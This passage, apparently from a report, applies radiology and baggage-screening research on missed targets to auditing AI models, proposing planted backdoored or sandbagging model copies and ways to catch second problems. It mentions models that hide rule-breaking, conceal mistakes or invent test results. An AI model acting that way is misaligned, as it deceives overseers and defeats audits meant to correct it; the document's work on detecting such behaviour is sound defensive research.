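A team that wants to measure an auditor's usual miss rate should plant cases rarely and withhold the answers until the auditor has finished. If the team wants to make auditors more alert, it should plant cases often and give the answers quickly. However, a hit rate measured under frequent planting holds only while the planting continues. Withholding the answers does not fix this, because Becker and colleagues found that frequently planted targets became easier to detect even without feedback.

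A small number of planted cases proves less than people might expect. Suppose an auditor has a true miss rate of *m* and inspects *n* independent planted cases. The chance of finding the problem in all of them is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that would still produce a perfect score 5% of the time is

*m* = 1 − ⁿ√0.05

For 20 cases, the twentieth root of 0.05 is about 0.86, so *m* is about 14%. An auditor who finds 20 out of 20 could still be missing one problem in seven. For larger *n*, *m* is roughly 3 divided by *n*.

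The table gives 95% confidence limits. For perfect scores it shows only an upper limit.

| Planted cases | Missed | Miss rates consistent with the result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | up to 45% |
| 20 | 0 | up to 14% |
| 59 | 0 | up to 5% |
| 299 | 0 | up to 1% |
| 20 | 3 | 3% to 38% |
| 50 | 15 | 18% to 45% |

The last row is the Boston clinic's result. Even after nine months of planting cases, the 30% miss rate was uncertain by more than ten percentage points in either direction. Comparing two methods takes even more cases. A team would need about 80 planted cases for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between miss rates of 30% and 12%.

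These figures assume the cases are independent. If a team makes 20 planted models from four recipes, an auditor who can spot one model from a recipe will probably spot the others from that recipe. With a correlation of 0.5 between models from the same recipe, the 20 models provide about as much information as seven independent ones, and a perfect score is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 35%.

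A team can also use planted cases to estimate how many real problems remain, a method that software engineers call *error seeding*. Suppose auditors find 35 of 50 planted problems and also find seven real ones. If real problems are as easy to find as planted ones, there are probably about ten real problems, three of them still undiscovered. Uncertainty about the miss rate alone means the total could be anywhere from about nine to 13. If real problems are harder to find, more remain.

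None of these numbers measures false alarms, which can only be measured on clean cases. Nobody can be certain that a real model is clean. The closest substitute is a copy of a model that has had harmless extra training, like the decoys in the auditing game on sandbagging. An auditor who accuses none of 59 such copies probably has a false alarm rate below 5%.

### Planting models and views in an audit

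An audit team could plant whole models or single views. To plant whole models, someone outside the team would copy the model under audit, train a hidden behaviour into some copies and a harmless habit into others, and keep the list of which is which. The planted models have to be copies of the model under audit because auditors would immediately notice one of *AuditBench*'s Llama models among a company's own. The auditors would know that some models might be planted, but not how many or which, and would learn the answers only after submitting a written verdict.

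The person with the list of planted models would also have to check every alarming verdict before the team shared it. Otherwise a planted backdoor could delay a product launch, much as a fictional patient could cause a pointless phone call. The team would also need to keep the planted models off any system that real users can reach.

Planted models test the whole audit, including whether the tools show the problem and whether the auditor opens the right view. They also take a lot of time to audit. At the sandbagging game's rate of 32 person-hours per model, auditing 20 planted models would take 640 person-hours and auditing 59 would take almost 1,900, not counting the time needed to train them.

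Planted views take much less work. Someone could take a few features that revealed a known backdoor in another copy of the model and add them to the auditor's short list. If auditors spend half a minute on each feature, 20 planted features take ten minutes. Putting two in each of ten audits would barely change how often auditors see a suspicious view. However, the list puts these views in front of the auditor, so they measure only recognition and decision errors, not how often auditors fail to open the right view or how often a sparse autoencoder has no feature for the problem.

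AI auditors could check hundreds of models with planted behaviours more cheaply than any human team could. Running an AI auditor many times on the same model, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, gives a precise hit rate for that model. To learn how well the auditor finds other problems, a team needs to plant more kinds of behaviour.

To make auditors more alert, a team could start a session with a burst of 40 views, half of them from known problems, and reveal the answer after each one. This would take about 20 minutes. Nobody has tested such bursts on auditors, but if they respond as baggage searchers do, they will flag more real problems in the views that follow, along with more harmless ones. That is worthwhile for suspected triggers, which an auditor can test quickly, but less so for sentences that merely sound deceptive, because each false alarm could take hours to investigate.

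### Are planted problems too easy?

The main objection is that planted problems may be easier to find than natural ones, as when fake guns are projected into unlikely places in baggage X-rays. If so, a high score is only weak evidence that auditors would find natural problems, but a low score is still informative, because auditors who miss 30% of the easy problems will probably miss at least that share of the hard ones. Scores can also show which of two methods works better, if planting does not favour one of them. For example, if only the models with planted problems had received extra training, a tool that compares a model before and after such training would have an unfair advantage.

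The Boston researchers avoided artificial tumours by planting mammograms of real cancers. Auditors could similarly be tested on an old snapshot of a model with a naturally arising problem that was found later, such as the early versions of Mythos Preview that hid their rule-breaking. Few such snapshots exist, and auditors who have read about the problem could recognise it, so a team would have to save these snapshots for new staff or for AI auditors that had not seen the reports.

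Auditors might also learn what planted problems look like and search for those. Riz à Porta and colleagues raise the same concern about screeners who look for flaws in the projected image instead of weapons. To check for this, the team can ask auditors, after their verdicts, which cases they think someone planted. If they guess better than chance among the cases with problems, the planted ones differ in some way that auditors can detect. Giving the clean copies a similar amount of extra training would remove one clue. The team should also stop using each kind of problem once it has told auditors the answer, and keep some kinds that auditors have never practised on. Auditors who do well on familiar kinds but badly on new ones have learned only to find the kinds they practised on.

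Whether planted models are worth the time is harder to judge, because auditing them leaves less time for real ones. The time is easier to justify for measurement, since without known answers a team that finds nothing cannot tell whether the model is clean or they missed a problem. The case is weaker if the only purpose is to keep auditors alert. In Chen and Howe's comparison at equal workload, planted targets did not convincingly improve discrimination over a second reader, and real auditors would also face more varied targets than a blurred disc.

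## Why does finding one problem make the next easier to miss?

Most of the searches described so far had at most one target per case, but a patient can have more than one abnormality, and a model more than one hidden problem. Radiologists who have found one abnormality in an image are more likely to miss another, an effect they call *satisfaction of search*. Psychologists often prefer the term *subsequent search misses*, because the older name implies a cause that many of them doubt.

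### An extra nodule on the film

The radiologist W. J. Tuddenham raised the problem in 1962. The idea at the time was that radiologists stop looking too soon because their first find gives them a satisfying account of the image. Nobody tested this idea for almost 30 years, according to *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021).

A fair test is hard with ordinary patients, because those with two abnormalities may differ from those with one in many other ways. In *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1990) avoided this problem by adding a simulated lung nodule to images that already showed another abnormality. They placed the nodule away from the original abnormality, so the original looked the same with or without it, and they scored only readers' reports of the original. The readers' average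 accuracy, measured from their ROC curves, was significantly lower with the nodule present. The evidence was weaker when the team pooled all the answers into a single curve.

Researchers have since found the effect in abdominal and skeletal X-rays and in scans of patients with several injuries. Adamo and colleagues cite an estimate that the effect accounts for up to a third of certain kinds of reading error. Students who search for Ts among Ls show it too, so it does not depend on medical training or on anything specific to X-rays.

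### Three explanations

The first attempts to confirm that radiologists stop early failed. In 1991 Berbaum's group timed radiologists and found that they spent as long on chest films with an added nodule as on films without one. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues then recorded the gaze of 20 radiologists (*Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect*, 1998). On films with a nodule, the radiologists looked at the abnormalities they missed for an average of 9.4 seconds, about as long as the 9.5 seconds they spent looking at abnormalities on films without a nodule before reporting them. Because they had looked at the missed abnormalities for so long, stopping too soon can't explain these misses, which are recognition or decision errors in Kundel's scheme.

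Total reading time is a poor measure of searching, however, because it includes time spent examining the first find. *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2013 experiment on chest CT that separated the two. When some slices contained an added nodule, readers spent 9 seconds longer on those slices and 12 seconds less on all the others. Their total time hardly changed, even though they searched the rest of the scan less. Most of these readers were trainees, whose habits may differ from those of experienced radiologists.

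After finding one target, people may also search more for things that resemble it, an effect researchers call *perceptual set*. In a simulated baggage search with nearly 100 kinds of target, people missed fewer second targets when the two items had the same colour or belonged together, like a gun and bullets, and fewest when the items were identical. They still missed some identical items, so perceptual set cannot be the only cause of the misses.

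Experience may weaken this tuning. *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers* (Adamo, Roque and colleagues, 2023) tested 34 people with experience of breast imaging and 42 students on simulated mammograms. Each image contained up to two lesions, which could be masses or specks of calcium. After finding one lesion, students found 36.7% of second lesions of the same kind but 18.9% of those of the other kind. The experienced group found 29.4% and 29.8%, respectively. Both groups were quicker to find a second lesion of the same kind. But the experienced readers were no more accurate overall than the students, and both groups clicked on healthy tissue in more than half of the images, so the simulations may not have let the experienced readers use much of their expertise.

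The remaining explanation is that a first find uses up attention and memory, because people have to keep it in mind while they go on searching. In letter searches, they are prone to miss a second target if their gaze lands on it 200 to 500 milliseconds after the first, a lapse called the *attentional blink*. Clutter around a second target makes people miss it more often, although the same clutter does not affect a target that appears alone. People miss fewer second targets when the first disappears from the screen as soon as they find it.

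According to the review by Adamo and colleagues, radiologists had not explicitly tested this explanation, and it does not show why a target that someone has already found should keep using up capacity. A half-second lapse also cannot explain why radiologists miss an abnormality that they look at for nine seconds.

The review proposes a theory that combines the evidence. People search with a mental template of what they are looking for, and the first find becomes that template. It occupies working memory and draws attention to similar things until it fades. Searching longer after the first find gives the template time to fade, so in this theory short searches can go with more misses even if stopping early is not the main cause.

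### Ghosts in the forest

Hollingworth and colleagues suspected that simple letter displays had hidden the role of early stopping. People can check separate letters one by one and know when they have finished, but a radiologist can always look again at a cloudy patch of tissue. In August 2026 the team published a study in which people searched for semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and jungles. One face in each scene stood out fairly well, and the other blended into its surroundings.

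Each of the 36 scenes came in three versions, with both faces, only the obvious one, or only the faint one. Sixty untrained volunteers each saw one version of every scene, along with 24 other scenes that contained one obvious face or none. They clicked on every face they noticed, said whether it looked happy or angry, and ended the trial when they thought they had found them all. They had 30 minutes for all 60 scenes and got no feedback after the practice trials.

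The volunteers found 58.3% of the faint faces that appeared alone, but only 48.1% of the same faces when the scene also contained an obvious one. They found 95% of the obvious faces in either case.

The team compared two kinds of misses to see whether people had stopped early. When volunteers missed a faint face that was alone in its scene, they had searched for 16.5 seconds on average. When they found an obvious face but missed the faint one, they had searched for 12.8 seconds, not counting the time they took to report the first face. Finding the obvious face therefore shortened the search by nearly four seconds.

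Volunteers who searched longer after a first find also showed a smaller drop in detection (a correlation of −0.32). The team measured this extra search time on separate scenes that contained only an obvious face, so the correlation doesn't come from using the same trials for both measures. Each person saw only 12 scenes of each kind, so chance explains much of the variation in individual drops, and the true correlation may be stronger.

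Eighteen radiologists did a shorter version at a congress in Vienna. They found 68.5% of faint faces alone and 50.0% beside an obvious one. Trials lasted 31.9 seconds when they missed a lone faint face and 21.2 seconds when they found an obvious face but missed the faint one. The second figure includes roughly four seconds of reporting, which the team couldn't subtract because of a programming error. The sample is too small to show that radiologists are more prone to the effect than other people, but their training clearly did not protect them in an unfamiliar task.

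Some of this early stopping may have been reasonable. Each volunteer saw 36 scenes with an obvious face, and 12 of those (one in three) also had a faint one. Of the 24 scenes without an obvious face, 12 (one in two) had a faint one. A searcher who had picked up these proportions would give up sooner after finding an obvious face, just as searchers give up sooner when targets are rare. Hollingworth and colleagues mention the low share of two-face scenes as one possible reason for the early stopping in their task. In a 2019 experiment by Stothart and Brockmole, people who expected a second target searched for longer after finding the first.

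Early stopping is therefore a substantial cause of misses in this task, but the experiment does not rule out the other two explanations. The team did not record eye movements, so nobody knows how many of the missed faces the volunteers had looked at.

### How much of the effect is arithmetic?

Psychologists have often overestimated satisfaction of search because of how they calculated it. They compared how often people find a faint target when it is alone with how often they find it after finding an obvious one. The second rate excludes displays in which someone found the faint target first, which tend to be those where it was easy to see. Detection would therefore look worse after a first find even if that find had no effect.

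Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, worked out what to expect if the two finds are independent. Let *p* be the share of faint targets that people find when they are alone. Among displays in which someone finds both targets, let *q* be the share in which the obvious one came first. The expected rate of finding the faint target after the obvious one is

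*pq* / (*pq* + 1 − *p*)

Here *pq* stands for finding the faint target after the obvious one, and 1 − *p* for missing the faint target. The chance of finding the obvious target multiplies every term, so it cancels out.

In the forest experiment, the volunteers found both faces in 46.7% of two-face scenes. They found the obvious one first in 41.1% and the faint one first in 5.6%, so *q* is 41.1 / 46.7, or 0.88. With *p* at 0.583, the expected rate is

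(0.583 × 0.88) / (0.583 × 0.88 + 0.417) ≈ 0.55

Hollingworth and colleagues did the calculation separately for each person and got an average of 55.4%, compared with an observed rate of 46.2%. Of the 12-point gap between 58.3% and 46.2%, about three points come from the arithmetic and nine from a real effect.

| | 60 volunteers | 18 radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Faint face found when alone | 58.3% | 68.5% |
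| Faint face found beside an obvious one, in any order | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Expected after an obvious find, if finds are independent | 55.4% | 66.3% |
| Observed after an obvious find | 46.2% | 47.4% |

The correction can make a much bigger difference. Becker and colleagues applied it to two of their own experiments, in which 59 students searched for Ts and Os. The usual calculation showed a significant effect in both, but the correction removed it entirely. In another laboratory's data set, the effect shrank by about half but remained significant.

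The distortion grows as it becomes harder to predict which of the two targets people will find first, so it should be large for the simulated mammograms. In those images, people found 52.2% of lone lesions and 29.6% of second lesions, a drop of 22.6 points. If the two lesions in an image were equally easy to find, *q* would be 0.5 and the formula would give an expected rate of 35% for second lesions. The distortion could then account for about three quarters of the drop.

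Adamo and colleagues tried to avoid this by comparing each second lesion with the same lesion alone in an otherwise identical image. But when Becker and colleagues examined that method in the other laboratory's data, it reduced the calculated effect by only 8%. How easily someone spots a target varies from one look to the next, even in the same image.

The simplest safeguard is to count every detection of the faint target, whichever target was found first. The comparison between 58.3% and 48.1% does this, as did the 1990 study by Berbaum and colleagues. Some later radiology studies counted only the cases in which the reader had reported the added nodule.

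### Did the radiologist miss it or decide against reporting it?

Radiologists who leave a second abnormality out of a report may have noticed it but wanted more evidence than usual before reporting it. *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues, 2015) repeated the nodule experiment with modern digital X-rays. Twenty radiologists read 64 chest images with and without an added nodule. The nodule made them more reluctant to report anything else, but it did not reduce their ability to tell other abnormalities from normal anatomy or change how long they looked.

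The team then reanalysed its early studies of chest films and found the same reluctance, along with a real loss of accuracy. So a stricter criterion explained part of the effect in the 1990s, and by 2015 it seemed to explain all of it. Berbaum and colleagues do not know why the effect changed, but they suggest that changes in training and practice may be responsible.

Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2017), in *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography*, found the same pattern in 20 radiologists who were at or near the end of a working day. An added nodule lowered the typical hit rate for other abnormalities from 39% to 33% and the false alarm rate from 10% to 5%. The criterion c, calculated from these rates, rose from about 0.78 to 1.04. The calculated d′ also rose slightly, from 1.0 to 1.2, which can happen when a reader only becomes stricter.

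A remedy that makes people search for longer would do little for this kind of omission.

### Checklists, dyes and marks

Tuddenham suggested in 1962 that radiologists could guard against such misses by searching each film in a systematic order. In 2000 Berbaum, Franken and colleagues asked 20 readers to say aloud what they were attending to, so that the team could distinguish failures of recognition from wrong decisions (*Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*). An added nodule interfered less than usual with the detection of other abnormalities, and the team wondered whether each reader had made up an informal checklist in order to have something to say. This made a version of Tuddenham's idea look promising, although the study had not been designed to test it.

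Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2006) tested this in *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?* Twenty readers used a printed checklist to read 57 chest films with and without a nodule. The nodule no longer measurably affected how well they detected other abnormalities, but they did badly whether or not it was there. Their average area under the ROC curve was 0.68, compared with 0.75 for the readers who had talked through the same films. Berbaum and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not justify recommending a checklist.

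A drawback of the printed checklist was that readers had to turn away from the image to fill it in. In *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities*, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2016) had 20 radiologists go through a checklist aloud instead. An added nodule made them much more reluctant to report other abnormalities, and the checklist did not reduce that reluctance.

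The 2021 review by Adamo and colleagues appears to contradict this, since it states that checklists "did affect SSM error rates" (SSM means subsequent search misses). But the word "not" seems to be missing. The sentence contrasts these studies with a search for single targets in which checklists did help, and the 2016 result leaves little doubt that "did not" was meant.

Tools that make abnormalities easier to see have not solved the problem either. Radiologists sometimes inject a dye that shows up brightly on an X-ray. In a 1994 study of abdominal images, the dye increased satisfaction of search, perhaps because the bright areas drew attention away from the rest of the image.

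Computer marks on the first abnormality did not help readers detect others, even when the marks were never wrong. In *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues (2007) gave 16 readers simulated marks that always pointed to the added nodule. The readers reported more nodules than readers in an earlier experiment, but adding the nodule still lowered the area under their ROC curves for other abnormalities from 0.68 to 0.65. The marks should have reduced this effect if its main cause were the effort of finding the nodule. The readers may also have been stricter about what they reported than in earlier experiments, which Berbaum and colleagues suggest could mean that they searched less for anything without a mark.

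### Taking the first find away

Removing the first target has produced the most promising results. In a 2013 experiment by Cain and Mitroff, people searching for letters missed fewer second targets when the first one vanished as soon as they found it. In a follow-up, the search ended when people found the first target, and the same display returned a few trials later without it. People then found the remaining target as often as they found one that had been the only target from the start.

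Both experiments fit the idea that a visible first find occupies memory. The follow-up would also work against early stopping, because it gives people a new search to complete, so it is better evidence for the remedy than for any one explanation. In their review, Adamo and colleagues call for tests with real images, for instance by covering up an abnormality once a radiologist has marked it.

Training may be another remedy, although the evidence is hard to interpret. In *Satisfaction of Search Can Be Ameliorated by Perceptual Learning*, Park, Branch and Hegdé (2022) trained a small group of volunteers to detect camouflaged objects against one kind of background, such as foliage. Afterwards, the volunteers no longer showed a significant effect on that background, but they still did on one they had not practised on.

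The team's measure could have produced this result by itself. The team compared how often people found a lone faint target with how often they found both a faint target and an obvious one. Before training, people found about 30% of lone faint targets and 75% of lone obvious ones. If finding one target didn't affect finding the other, people would find both in only 22.5% of displays, which would look like satisfaction of search. This false effect would disappear if training made the obvious targets almost impossible to miss. Counting all the faint targets people found, with and without an obvious one present, would show whether anything else had changed.

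### Looking for a second problem in a model

Auditors have a strong reason to stop searching after finding one problem. Someone who discovers a backdoor has an important result to report and many tests to run, which leave less time to search. Radiologists in the CT experiment spent 12 fewer seconds on the rest of the scan. An auditor who spends three days confirming a backdoor may never return to the list of unread features.

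Stopping a search after the first finding makes sense only if a second problem is unlikely, but one problem in a model may well make others more likely. A training flaw that leads a model to hide a mistake could also lead it to invent a test result. Anthropic's September card lists ten patterns of concerning behaviour in one model.

The results on removed targets suggest a procedure for audits. The auditor writes down the first find in enough detail for someone to investigate it later, then keeps searching for a fixed number of hours before anyone starts testing the find. Writing it down means the auditor no longer has to keep it in mind. The software should also hide the features associated with the find so that they do not keep drawing attention, but it should leave the transcripts visible, because a second problem may occur in the same conversation as the first.

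A team could go further and suppress those features in a copy of the model, so that the first behaviour no longer appears. But suppression changes how the model works, and could weaken a second problem or create a new one. The team would have to check any further finding on the original model.

Another auditor can then search the remaining material without knowing what the first one found. A new auditor would help less if the first problem were still visible, because an obvious problem would probably catch their attention first too. A team using AI auditors can easily start a new run with no record of the earlier one. This matters because the Petri summaries misled many of the *AuditBench* agents that read them.

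Auditors may also notice a second problem but leave it out of the report because it seems minor beside the first. A report form could include a prompt to list every further finding, however small, but the spoken checklist failed, so this may not help much either.

*AuditBench* cannot show whether any of this happens in audits, because each of its models has only one planted behaviour. To test for it, a team could train an obvious and a subtle behaviour into one copy of a model, and each behaviour alone into two other copies. But unlike adding a nodule to an X-ray, which leaves the rest of the image untouched, training in a second behaviour changes the network and may make the first easier or harder to find.

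Planted views avoid this difficulty. Half of the auditors could receive a list of 100 features that includes one subtle sign of a backdoor. The other half could receive the same list with one harmless feature replaced by a glaring sign of a different problem. If the second group flags the subtle feature less often, the glaring one is responsible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 58% to 48%, the team would need about 390 independent readings of each list. Recruiting that many human auditors would be very hard, but AI auditors could do the readings cheaply if the team used many different subtle features.

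## Why do searchers overlook what they were not told to look for?

Searchers can miss a problem because they have already found another one, or because they were told to look for something else. In 2013 Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules in five chest CT scans. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the 24 did not report it.

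Psychologists use the term *inattentional blindness* for failing to notice something fully visible but unexpected while attending to something else. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews 14 medical papers on the effect, including the gorilla study. Eye tracking in that study showed that more than half of the radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked directly at it. All 25 people without medical training who did the same task also missed it.

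In *How did I miss that?*, Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill (2017) raise the fair objection to drawing medical lessons from the gorilla experiments that radiologists have no reason to look for gorillas. In the original experiment, about half of the people who counted passes in a ball game failed to notice an actor in a gorilla suit, but the effect disappears if the experimenter tells them to watch for a gorilla as well.

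*Incidental findings* are closer to what an auditor might overlook. These are possible signs of disease unrelated to the reason for the scan, such as a tumour on a chest X-ray ordered to check for pneumonia. Radiologists know they are supposed to report these findings.

### A breast tumour in a lung scan

In *The invisible breast cancer* (2021), Williams, Carrigan and colleagues asked 50 radiologists to click on every lung nodule of at least 3 millimetres in a series of chest CT scans. The final scan came from a real patient, who had 11 nodules, swollen lymph nodes and a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across. The mass was visible on 17 of the 66 slices. When asked afterwards whether this scan had shown signs of breast cancer, 33 radiologists (66%) said no, and 15 (30%) said no when asked about swollen lymph nodes.

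The true miss rate for the mass may be slightly higher. Two of the 17 radiologists who said yes when asked about breast cancer had just answered that they noticed no other medically relevant findings, so the question may have prompted their yes.

Radiologists who missed the mass had been practising for about as long as those who reported it, and were about as good at finding nodules. Those who missed it looked at it for half a second on average, compared with 2.3 seconds for those who reported it, although the evidence for this difference is weak. More radiologists noticed the lymph nodes than the mass. Williams and colleagues suggest that this is because the nodes lay inside the chest wall, while the mass lay outside it, where there are no lung nodules to find.

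The team then showed the same scan to 30 other radiologists and gave them a list of options to tick, including a breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Only one missed the mass, and three missed the nodes. Nobody ticked either option when shown a normal scan. The mass was therefore easy to see for radiologists who had it in mind.

This comparison probably exaggerates how much a wider instruction would help, because the list named the abnormalities that the first group had missed, which an instruction like "Report anything unusual" would not do. The second group also read only two scans, on their own computers, and did not have to mark nodules one by one. A list may also cause false alarms, since 14 of the 30 ticked pneumonia, which Williams and colleagues do not mention among the patient's abnormalities.

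Hults and colleagues describe a comparison with more patients, using brain scans from 60 people with known lesions. In routine readings, neuroradiologists missed the lesions in 21 people (35%). Two radiologists who were told to look for that kind of lesion missed them in an average of 4.5 people (7.5%). The comparison included only people with lesions, so it can't show whether the instruction also caused false alarms.

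Focusing on one organ seems to do less harm when searchers are also told to look for anything else of concern. In another experiment from the review, 37 radiologists read abdominal scans of people they believed were offering to donate either a liver or a kidney. They searched that organ more thoroughly, but did not find significantly fewer abnormalities in the other one. However, they found only 44% of the abnormalities overall, and the study was small enough to have missed a modest difference between the organs.

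### This rabbit, or any furniture

Wolfe and colleagues wanted a laboratory task in which people know about every target and still miss one kind far more often than the other. They had 12 volunteers memorise three pictures of specific objects, such as one particular rabbit, and three categories, such as furniture. The volunteers had to pass a memory test without a mistake, so they knew the categories. They then searched displays of up to 16 objects for any of the six targets.

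Two more experiments, each with 12 people, varied how common the two kinds of target were.

| Share of targets that came from a category | Specific objects missed | Category members missed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 14% |
| 50% (first experiment) | 9% | 27% |
| 50% (second experiment) | 9% | 23% |
| 20% | 5% | 37.5% |
| 20%, with up to two targets in a display | 3.6% | 36.6% |

When category members were rare, people missed more than a third of them, even though the objects were in plain view and easy to recognise (chairs, for example). Rarity explains part of this, because people usually miss rare targets more often. But people also missed far more category members than targets of the other kind when the two were equally common.

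People take longer to recognise a member of a category than a picture they have memorised. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that when people look for both at once, the quickly found pictures influence how long they search before giving up, so they often stop too early to find the category members. In an earlier experiment, people who searched only for categories made errors on fewer than 10% of displays. This suggests that mixing the two kinds of target contributes to the misses, though in the 2017 data the difference between mixed searches and searches for six categories fell just short of the strict threshold for significance.

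Satisfaction of search does not explain these misses. People found a category member about as often when a specific target was also present as when it was alone. When a display held two category members, people found both 57% of the time, more than the 42% expected if the two finds were independent. Wolfe and colleagues therefore wondered whether reminders would help. In later experiments with the same task, occasional reminders did not reduce the misses, and a checklist that required an answer about every target prevented only some of them.

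### Focused briefs

None of these experiments involved people who audit AI models, so what follows is inference. An auditor told to "look for features that respond to this trigger" has a specific target, while one told to "look for deception" has only a category, even though the instruction sounds just as clear. Deception is also harder to search for than furniture, because people agree on what furniture looks like. It might appear as a feature about concealment, a decoded sentence that contradicts the model's answer, or a caveat that the model represented but left out. An auditor looking for both the trigger and deception will probably find the trigger more reliably, especially if signs of deception are rarer.

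A team could replace the category "deception" with specific examples, such as "decoded text which shows that the model never ran the test it reports". This should help auditors find similar cases but make them more likely to overlook other kinds of deception.

A focused brief helps searchers find what they are looking for. Williams and colleagues cite a large body of research in which radiologists detected relevant abnormalities more often when they knew the patient's history. But an auditor with a focused brief may miss even a glaring problem of another kind. For example, an auditor who expects a trigger to be an object might ignore a texture, although the style triggers in the crowd survey were hard to find for other reasons too.

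A search method can unintentionally narrow what searchers look for. Anthropic's AI auditor looked for places where decoded activations differed from the model's written output. This is a good way to find a concealed lie, but it could miss a harmful aim stated openly in that output.

Displays can narrow attention too. Hults and colleagues describe an experiment in which surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model cadaver. Of the 17 who used an ordinary display, 12 noticed a stray screw or a misplaced nerve, compared with only one of the 15 who saw outlines of the anatomy drawn over the picture. The group with outlines did steer more accurately. The effect did not appear in a later experiment with a video of surgery, perhaps because the viewers had less to do. An auditing tool that highlights features related to deception might similarly make everything else on the screen easier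 to miss.

### Open briefs

An auditor told to "report anything that would worry you" is free to report any finding, but gets little help in choosing views or recognising subtle signs. The nearest evidence comes from doctors reading text. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) gave 90 physicians four written radiology reports and 12 minutes to describe any abnormalities. One report contained an out-of-place sentence. For half of the physicians, it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, and 75% of them noticed it. For the other half, it was a normal eye examination result in the middle of a description of the patient's bones, and only 22% noticed it.

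Some of the others may have seen the eye result but not thought it worth mentioning, because it was normal and nobody asked about it directly. Still, the difference suggests that someone reading a list of text excerpts with an open brief would notice a trigger made of gibberish but might miss one made of ordinary programming terms among excerpts of code.

Searchers with open briefs also find many things that do not matter. Wolfe and colleagues cite a review in which 24% of scans contained an incidental finding, and a study of 5,800 people whose head scans showed a possible one in about 10% of cases. Doctors followed up about 3%, and most of those had no direct clinical consequences. A large model contains far more harmless oddities than a human head, so an auditor with an open brief could spend most of their time on them.

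If one auditor has to do both kinds of search, they should probably do the open one first, before the focused brief shapes what they expect. Some radiologists say they look at a scan before reading why another doctor ordered it.

A team could test the wording of its briefs by planting an obvious sign of a problem in a list of features. Two groups of auditors would receive the same list, one with a focused brief that does not mention the sign and the other with an open brief. Each auditor could be tested only once, because people who have been asked about one surprise will watch for others. If 66% missed the sign with the focused brief and 30% with the open one, a test with about 30 auditors in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

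### Dividing the briefs

A team could give each auditor a different target instead of asking one auditor to look for everything. Psychologists have proposed this for airports. In *The impact of relative prevalence on dual-target search for threat items*, Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2010) had 18 volunteers search X-ray images of objects for metal weapons, for bombs, or for both. Their ability to distinguish images with a target from those without one (d′) was 2.4 for weapons alone, 2.2 for bombs alone and 1.8 for both. Their criterion, or how readily they reported a target, did not measurably change.

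The University of Southampton's *Why our brains make mistakes when looking for weapons* (2015) describes eye-tracking results that help explain the loss. The X-ray images show metal in blue and explosives in orange. Students who searched for one of these looked mainly at objects of its colour. Those who searched for both looked less at blue and orange objects and more at irrelevant green ones. *Search for two categories of target produces fewer fixations to target-color items* (Menneer, Stroud and colleagues, 2012) also reports that a joint search is less effective than two separate ones. Stroud, Menneer and Cave suggest that two screeners should check each image, each specialising in a different kind of threat.

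The gain may be smaller than these results imply, because two specialists also produce two sets of false alarms. Suppose two specialists, with d′ of 2.4 and 2.2, each check every bag with a neutral criterion, and staff open the bag if either reports a threat. If their errors are independent, they will find about 89% of threats and raise a false alarm on 24% of clean bags, a combined d′ of about 1.95. One person who searches for both threats with a d′ of 1.8 would find 82% and raise a false alarm on 18% of clean bags. Two people who each looked for everything might do as well as the specialists, but Godwin and colleagues did not test this.

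Their experiment also favoured specialists. In every condition, half of the displays contained a target, so weapons were twice as common in the search for weapons alone as in the joint search with equal numbers of weapons and bombs. At a real airport, specialising would not make weapons more common. Each specialist would see fewer targets than someone who looked for everything, and would probably miss a larger share of them as a result.

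People can search for guns and knives together as if they were one category, because both appear blue. By analogy, each auditor's brief should group problems that look alike in the views, even if they are otherwise unrelated. One auditor could look for strange strings in text excerpts, and another for decoded sentences about hiding something.

Each specialist would probably overlook the other's targets, which does little harm if both read the same material. The greater risk is a problem that is in nobody's brief. Hults and colleagues suggest adding reviewers with different expectations or goals. In an audit, one of them could have an open brief and not be told what the specialists are looking for. That auditor should catch some of the glaring problems outside the specialists' briefs, but would probably still miss the subtle ones. AI auditors would make this arrangement cheap, but a narrow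 prompt may not affect them as a narrow task affects people.

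## How much does a second reader add?

In *double reading*, two people search the same mammogram for any sign of cancer. This is standard in European breast screening programmes, whereas a single reader is the norm in the United States, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. Programmes have published results for well over a million women, so there is good evidence on what the second reader adds.

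### Who sees what, and who decides

Programmes differ in whether the second reader sees the first one's opinion and in how they resolve disagreements. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) describes a Dutch region where neither reader sees the other's opinion. If either reader wants a *recall*, the woman comes back for more tests.

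In England, when two readers disagree, the case goes to *arbitration*. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, report that a third reader made the decision at 13 of the 46 centres in a large trial, and a group made it at the other 33. The English software can hide the first reader's opinion by showing the word "Entered" instead, but it did so for only 34% of the women in their study.

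Norwegian readers score each breast from 1 (no sign of cancer) to 5. If either reader gives a score of 2 or more, the case goes to a meeting for discussion, even when both readers agree. In 2024, 7.2% of examinations went to such a meeting and 3.2% led to a recall, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. Screening found cancer in 0.63%.

### More cancers, and sometimes fewer recalls

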